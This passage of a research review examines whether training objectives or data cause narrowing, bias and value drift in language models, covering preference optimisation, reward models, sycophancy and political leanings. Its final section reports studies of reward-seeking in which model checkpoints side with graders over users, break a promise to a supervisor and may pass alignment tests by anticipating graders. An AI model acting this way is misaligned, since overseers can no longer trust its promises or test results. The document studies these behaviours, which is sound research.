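That calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, their estimate corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. The power is then 1.057, and 70% becomes 71%. With β = 0.001, the power would be 6.7 again. The bias exists, but how much it narrows a model depends heavily on the length of the answers and the strength of the penalty.

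### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The researchers reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers. The table gives average diversity scores, where 100 would mean that the answers have nothing in common.

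| | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method roughly doubled diversity, but simply asking for five answers produced between 59% and 89% of that gain. The pattern was similar for questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". A hundred single-answer requests covered 10% of the possible answers, while lists covered 64% and lists with probabilities covered 67%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96% with either kind of list.

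The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the variety must have survived training. This does not identify the cause of the narrowing, since a model could keep unused variety whether the annotators or the penalty had pushed it towards one answer.

### How the two causes combine

The two sides' main claims are compatible. Xiao and colleagues show that the objective distorts even perfect preference data, and Zhang and colleagues show that an ordinary objective amplifies a bias in the data. Both effects appear in the same formula, which divides the strength of the annotators' bias (α) by a setting of the objective (β).

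In the earlier example, 60% of people choose A and the reference model gives it 70%. Suppose the two answers are equally good, and people choose A more often only because it is more typical. Then α, applied to whole answers, must be about 0.48. The table gives A's share at the optimum.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People favour typical answers | 99.3% | 78% |
| People judge only quality | 70% | 70% |

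The annotators' bias adds 29 points to A's share with the weak penalty and 8 with the strong one, so the effect of the data again depends on the objective. If unbiased annotators instead chose A by 60 to 40 because it really was better, the weak penalty alone would take A's share to 99.3%. Their recorded choices would be the same as the biased annotators' choices, so we cannot tell from the records which case applies.

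An experiment could separate the effects of the training objective from those of the preference data. Researchers would start several runs from the same reference model, training some on the original comparisons and others on comparisons in which both answers are equally typical. Within each set, they would vary β and try the preference-matching term as well as the KL penalty, then compare the variety of answers at equal quality. Xiao and colleagues changed only the objective, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the prompt, so neither group ran this test.

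It would also have to track changes that occur before preference training. In Tulu 3, one of the model families Zhang and colleagues tested, the diversity of poems fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model was trained on preference data, so neither typicality bias in the comparisons nor the KL penalty could have caused that part. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three stages of post-training. One lost most of its diversity while learning from example answers and the other during DPO, which the paper attributes to differences in how broad the example data were.

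### What narrowing does to minority views

Narrowing is harmless in jokes about coffee, but it can also affect political answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites 2023 research in which models trained with the usual KL penalty expressed a limited range of views on political questions.

If the 60% who prefer answer A and the 40% who prefer B belong to different groups, the narrowing is also a group-level bias. With β = 0.1, the larger group gets the answer it prefers 99.3% of the time and the smaller group 0.7%. Over many questions, the model's combined answers may match the views of almost nobody. If 60% of people take one side on each of ten unrelated questions, a model that always gives the majority's answer produces a combination of views that only 0.6% of people hold (0.6¹⁰), though no single answer looks extreme.

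The proposed objectives would treat the minority very differently. The table again assumes that 60% of people prefer A and that the reference model gives A a probability of 70%.

| Objective | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without a penalty | 100% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 78% | 22% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% |
| Equal probability for all answers above a threshold | 50% | 50% |

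The first row shows the majority answer, which counting errors also rewards. The methods in the last two rows both preserve variety, but only preference matching reflects how many people hold each view. GX-Chen and colleagues' method would give B half of the answers even if only 1% of people preferred it, provided its score passed the threshold. That is sensible for molecules or proofs, where the aim is to find every good solution, but odd for a summary of public opinion.

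Preference matching has the opposite weakness on questions of fact. If 40% of annotators prefer a false answer, a perfectly matched model gives that answer 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching used only where no single answer is correct, so developers must decide which questions those are.

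## Comparisons of language models across training stages

To find the source of a language model's bias, researchers often test the model before and after a stage of its training. If the bias appears only afterwards, they attribute it to that stage. The comparison seldom shows whether the data or the objective caused the bias, because most stages change both.

| Stage | Typical data | Objective |
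|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books and code | Predict the next token |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Instructions with good answers | Predict the next token of the answer |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers and people's choices between them | Make preferred answers likelier, or maximise a reward model's score |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Problems whose solutions a program can check | Maximise the score |

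Unlike the other stages after pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, also called instruction tuning, keeps the pretraining loss and mainly changes the text. A bias that first appears at this stage is therefore probably an effect of the data. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effects of the objective from those of the data, because the comparison spans every later stage.

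### Swapping instruction data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied the data used in one training stage, fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that developers had used to fine-tune each one. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which produced 12 models.

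They tested for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice of the kind psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they used a control prompt that asked the model how much to allocate to some purpose, and a second prompt that first asked whether the figure should be above 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's average answers to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model has a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart the lists were.

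If pretraining determines the pattern of biases, models with the same pretrained base should have similar lists. If instruction data determine it, models with the same instruction data should. The silhouette score compares the two groupings. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its own group and *b* its average distance from the other group. The score is

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*,

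averaged over all the models. A score of 1 means tight groups far apart, and a score of 0 means that the groups overlap completely.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

The pretrained model mattered more, but 0.104 is still close to zero, so the groups are loose. When Itzhak and colleagues compared about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the values for the two groupings were closer together, at 0.066 and 0.034, and the grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant.

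The experiment may understate what fine-tuning can do. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models' average bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). However, the researchers found the same grouping among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

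The pretrained models in the main experiment, T5 and OLMo, differ in training objective and architecture as well as in data. T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in text, and OLMo by predicting the next token. Llama 2 and Mistral both learned by predicting the next token, and their biases still grouped by pretrained model, so the effect does not require different pretraining objectives.

### Where models learn to follow misleading cues

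Research on another kind of bias, giving in to misleading cues, points to post-training as a cause. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a remark by the user that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake record of the model having already chosen an answer. They counted a model as giving in if it answered correctly without the cue but picked the wrong answer the cue suggested when the cue was present. The table shows how many times this happened.

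| Model family | Pretrained | Post-trained | Pretrained as a share of post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

These counts probably exaggerate the contrast, because a model can give in only on questions it otherwise gets right, and a pretrained model may get fewer right in this format. Gupta and colleagues also report that the pretrained OLMo-2 model gave in on 5.3% of the questions it could answer, while the version fine-tuned on examples gave in on 57.7%. That is an elevenfold increase, whereas the counts for the pretrained and final models differ by a factor of about 26.

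The OLMo-2 rates also provide the best clue to the cause. Most of the change occurred before preference training or reinforcement learning began, in the stage that trains on example conversations with the same next-token loss as pretraining. In this model, the example conversations therefore probably did more than any new objective to make it follow cues. Training data could also explain Qwen's behaviour. Its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so the pretrained model may already have learned from text that resembles an assistant's. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it.

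### Whether post-training brings out a pattern fixed in pretraining

The two studies would be compatible if pretraining determined which biases a model is disposed to and post-training made them visible. Itzhak and colleagues' scores for three biases fit this account. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises, and the certainty effect is giving too much weight to a sure outcome.

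| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The pretrained scores are all close to zero, so most of the bias appeared during fine-tuning, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. But on the first two biases the two models' scores moved in opposite directions, and after the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores and most T5-based models positive ones. The silhouette scores could not have shown this growth in bias, because they compare fine-tuned models only with each other. These are favourable examples, however, because the researchers chose the two models partly for their different scores on these biases.

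*Echo Chamber* (2025) supports the account with small models pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others, so the reward selected among patterns that pretraining had supplied.

The evidence on misleading cues supports this account less well. If pretrained models had a hidden disposition to follow a cue, their internal activity should help predict which questions their post-trained versions will follow it on. Gupta and colleagues tried to make this prediction with and without the cue in the prompt, to control for question difficulty. In pretrained models other than Qwen, including the cue raised the AUC by only 1 to 9 percentage points. In the post-trained models, the same kind of predictor beat chance by 20 to 31 points. The clearest exception was the cue in which the user suggests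 an answer, which raised the AUC in pretrained models by 17 points. For most cues, post-training seems to have created much of the susceptibility, although this test would miss a disposition that the network stores in a more complicated form.

The studies also measure different things. A model that gives in to a cue gets a question wrong that it can otherwise answer correctly, while many tests of cognitive bias, such as choosing how much to allocate, have no right answer. Each of Gupta and colleagues' five model families also had its own post-training data, so their results cannot show whether pretraining determines which cues work best. Testing the seven cues on Itzhak and colleagues' 12 models could show this. If the account is right, all 12 should give in more often than the pretrained models, and the most effective cues should depend more on the pretrained model than on the instruction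 data.

### What a reward model takes from its starting model

A pretrained model can also influence a finished assistant through the reward model, which developers usually build from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every word in its vocabulary.

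Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The larger study found the same tendency across 54 versions of the questions. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower.

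Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data, loss and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a different dataset, the two came close together after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The original pretrained Llama and Gemma models differ in the same way in the probabilities they assign to the same words, so the difference began before post-training.

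The loss does not favour either set of values. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of answers, minimising it would reproduce people's choices whichever model training started from. Real datasets rarely include choices between "love" and "freedom", so the starting model probably determines the scores that the comparisons do not settle. The starting model is a third factor alongside the current data and objective, although earlier data and an earlier objective produced it. A developer who inspected only the preference data would not find the source of the bias.

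Some objectives may preserve the starting model's values for longer. Another pair of reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their objective included a term that protects the starting model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this term may also have protected the values, but they did not test this. When training uses a KL penalty, the starting model can influence the result in two ways, because it serves as the reference model and may also have shaped the reward. The evidence so far comes mostly from one-word answers, and the controlled experiments used models with only two or three billion parameters.

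Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also found that the starting model has a lasting influence. They asked models what to say to someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gives to being informative and to being kind. They trained all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than either the dataset or the method. But the developers of both starting models had already instruction-tuned them, so the starting model's influence cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

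### Political leanings from data about facts

A reward model can acquire a political leaning even if its training data contain almost no politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of pretrained models, on each of four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, science, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and obvious facts written by language models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually larger in larger models.

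Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content or wording in the datasets explained the leaning. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the leaning remained after they removed it. To test wording, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar leaning on the dataset of obvious facts, so wording may explain that result, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets. They did not reach a conclusion about the cause. The leaning also varied by topic, and was strong on labour unions but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

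The starting model is another possible cause. Pythia learned from a text collection called The Pile. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimate in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that The Pile has 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. For OLMo 3, a newer model, they estimate a ratio of about 1.7 in the pretraining text. The ratio was higher in the post-training data, at about 6.3 in the example answers and 4.5 in the preference data, though the post-training data contained less political material.

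Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 or 0.92 before post-training and reached 0.96 after fine-tuning on examples, so the model's political positions seem to have formed largely in pretraining.

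The correlations are weaker evidence about causes than they appear, because they are based on only eight issues and the pretraining datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's positions might therefore match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues used, had the lowest correlation with its own data, 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

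The test statements could also be the cause. A language model wrote them, and if it made one side's statements more accurate or more plausible, a reward model trained to favour truth would give that side higher scores. Those scores would differ between political sides but might be factually correct, so whether the difference counts as bias depends on the standard used. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could repeat the experiment with pretrained models that differ only in the political balance of their training text.

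### Different objectives on the same preference data

Changing only the objective, while keeping the starting model and data fixed, avoids the confounding between stages. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares three preference-training methods this way. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses a reward model and a KL penalty against a reference model. DPO drops the reward model but keeps the reference model. SimPO drops both and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely than the other by a set margin, after adjusting for length.

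The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on example answers, which had a large effect. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral on the issue they discussed. In another dataset, Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Training on WildChat raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, while training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point and raised the share of supportive answers by 15. Both datasets were used with the same loss function, so the examples caused the difference.

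Bhatia and colleagues then applied the three methods to UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They also made their own dataset, in which one answer to each question supports a position and the other opposes it. The table gives the change in the share of supportive answers, in percentage points. In the last row, the constructed data always favoured the supportive answer.

| Preference data and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
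|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| UltraFeedback, immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| UltraFeedback, climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Constructed, immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |

The choice of method made a difference of 53 points on the constructed data. The ranking of the methods also depended on the data. Of the methods, DPO increased support for immigration the least with UltraFeedback and the most with the constructed pairs.

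Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from standard datasets minimal. They explain that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually differ in style and seldom in position. That may be why most of the changes are modest, but a 27-point shift on climate change is larger than the 15-point shift that Alpaca caused on immigration.

The experiment shows that the training method matters, but not that PPO and DPO have different optima. The two methods share an optimum when they use the same penalty weight β and the reward model is accurate, so their different results must come from the settings, the reward model's errors or incomplete training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and lowering β did allow larger shifts. With DPO, lowering β produced smaller shifts, the opposite of what its optimum implies, so those runs probably stopped well short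 of the optimum.

Two studies from 2026 also find that the effect of an objective depends on the rest of the training setup. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* tests how accurately and evenly models reproduce the values of people in different countries. It applies DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to preferences from human annotators and from a GPT model. Neither method consistently improved accuracy or equality between countries. Human preferences preserved accuracy more reliably than the GPT model's did, but had no such advantage for equality.

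*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares how six preference objectives change the internal representations of three kinds of model. GRPO tended to make preferences easier to read from a model's internal activity, DPO often made them harder to read, and PPO and SimPO mostly left the original structure in place. These effects varied with the starting model. Because they are changes inside the network, they do not show which objective produces the least biased answers.

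### Whether a trained model pursues its reward

Even a precise description of the training objective may not show what a model has learned to do. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training a model with a reward does not usually make it seek reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot would come to seek the button press only if computations about reward had helped produce the rewarded actions.

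Turner answers the objection that training selects for models that collect a lot of reward by arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who pursue only that.

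A fairness reward has the same limitation. Suppose an employer rewards a model for interviewing men and women at equal rates. The model might learn a rule that treats them equally everywhere, or one that balances the rates only for the mix of applicants in training. Both rules would earn the same reward until that mix changed.

Turner's argument mainly concerns methods such as PPO, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. He also thought training on a wide range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward, and he expected reward to become a weaker, secondary aim in some systems.

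Modern language models fit those exceptions quite well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They investigated whether the model followed its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The model's behaviour cannot show which it follows when the same answer would satisfy all of them.

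They therefore created disagreements between graders and users by fine-tuning two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies use the style that their documents attribute to graders, the model is following the graders' preferences rather than a general tendency to use one style.

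Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints were not simply responding more strongly to any document. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

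Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then complete a task that was hard to finish without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents state | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

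The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the model becoming more honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty.

These results count against applying Turner's conclusion to models like o3, but they fit the mechanism he describes. A pretrained language model can already reason about graders, and if such reasoning leads to high scores, reinforcement learning will strengthen it. The study does not show that the model seeks reward in Turner's sense, which requires choosing reward over completing the task. In the promise test, the documents that produced the most dishonesty described a grader that rewarded completion, so the model never had to choose between the two. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish pursuing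 approval as an end from pursuing it as a means to something else.

They warn that a model of this kind may do well on alignment tests because it predicts that a grader will reward good behaviour. A test of group-level bias could have the same weakness, though they did not examine such a test. A model might treat men and women equally when a prompt looks like a fairness test but not in ordinary use.

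All four checkpoints come from one stage of one run, so a change in the kind of objective cannot explain the trend. The training tasks could still have contributed. Coding problems often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, so attending to the grader increases reward more than usual. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks, researchers could train one copy of the starting model with rewards and another to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, then give both the same conflicting documents.
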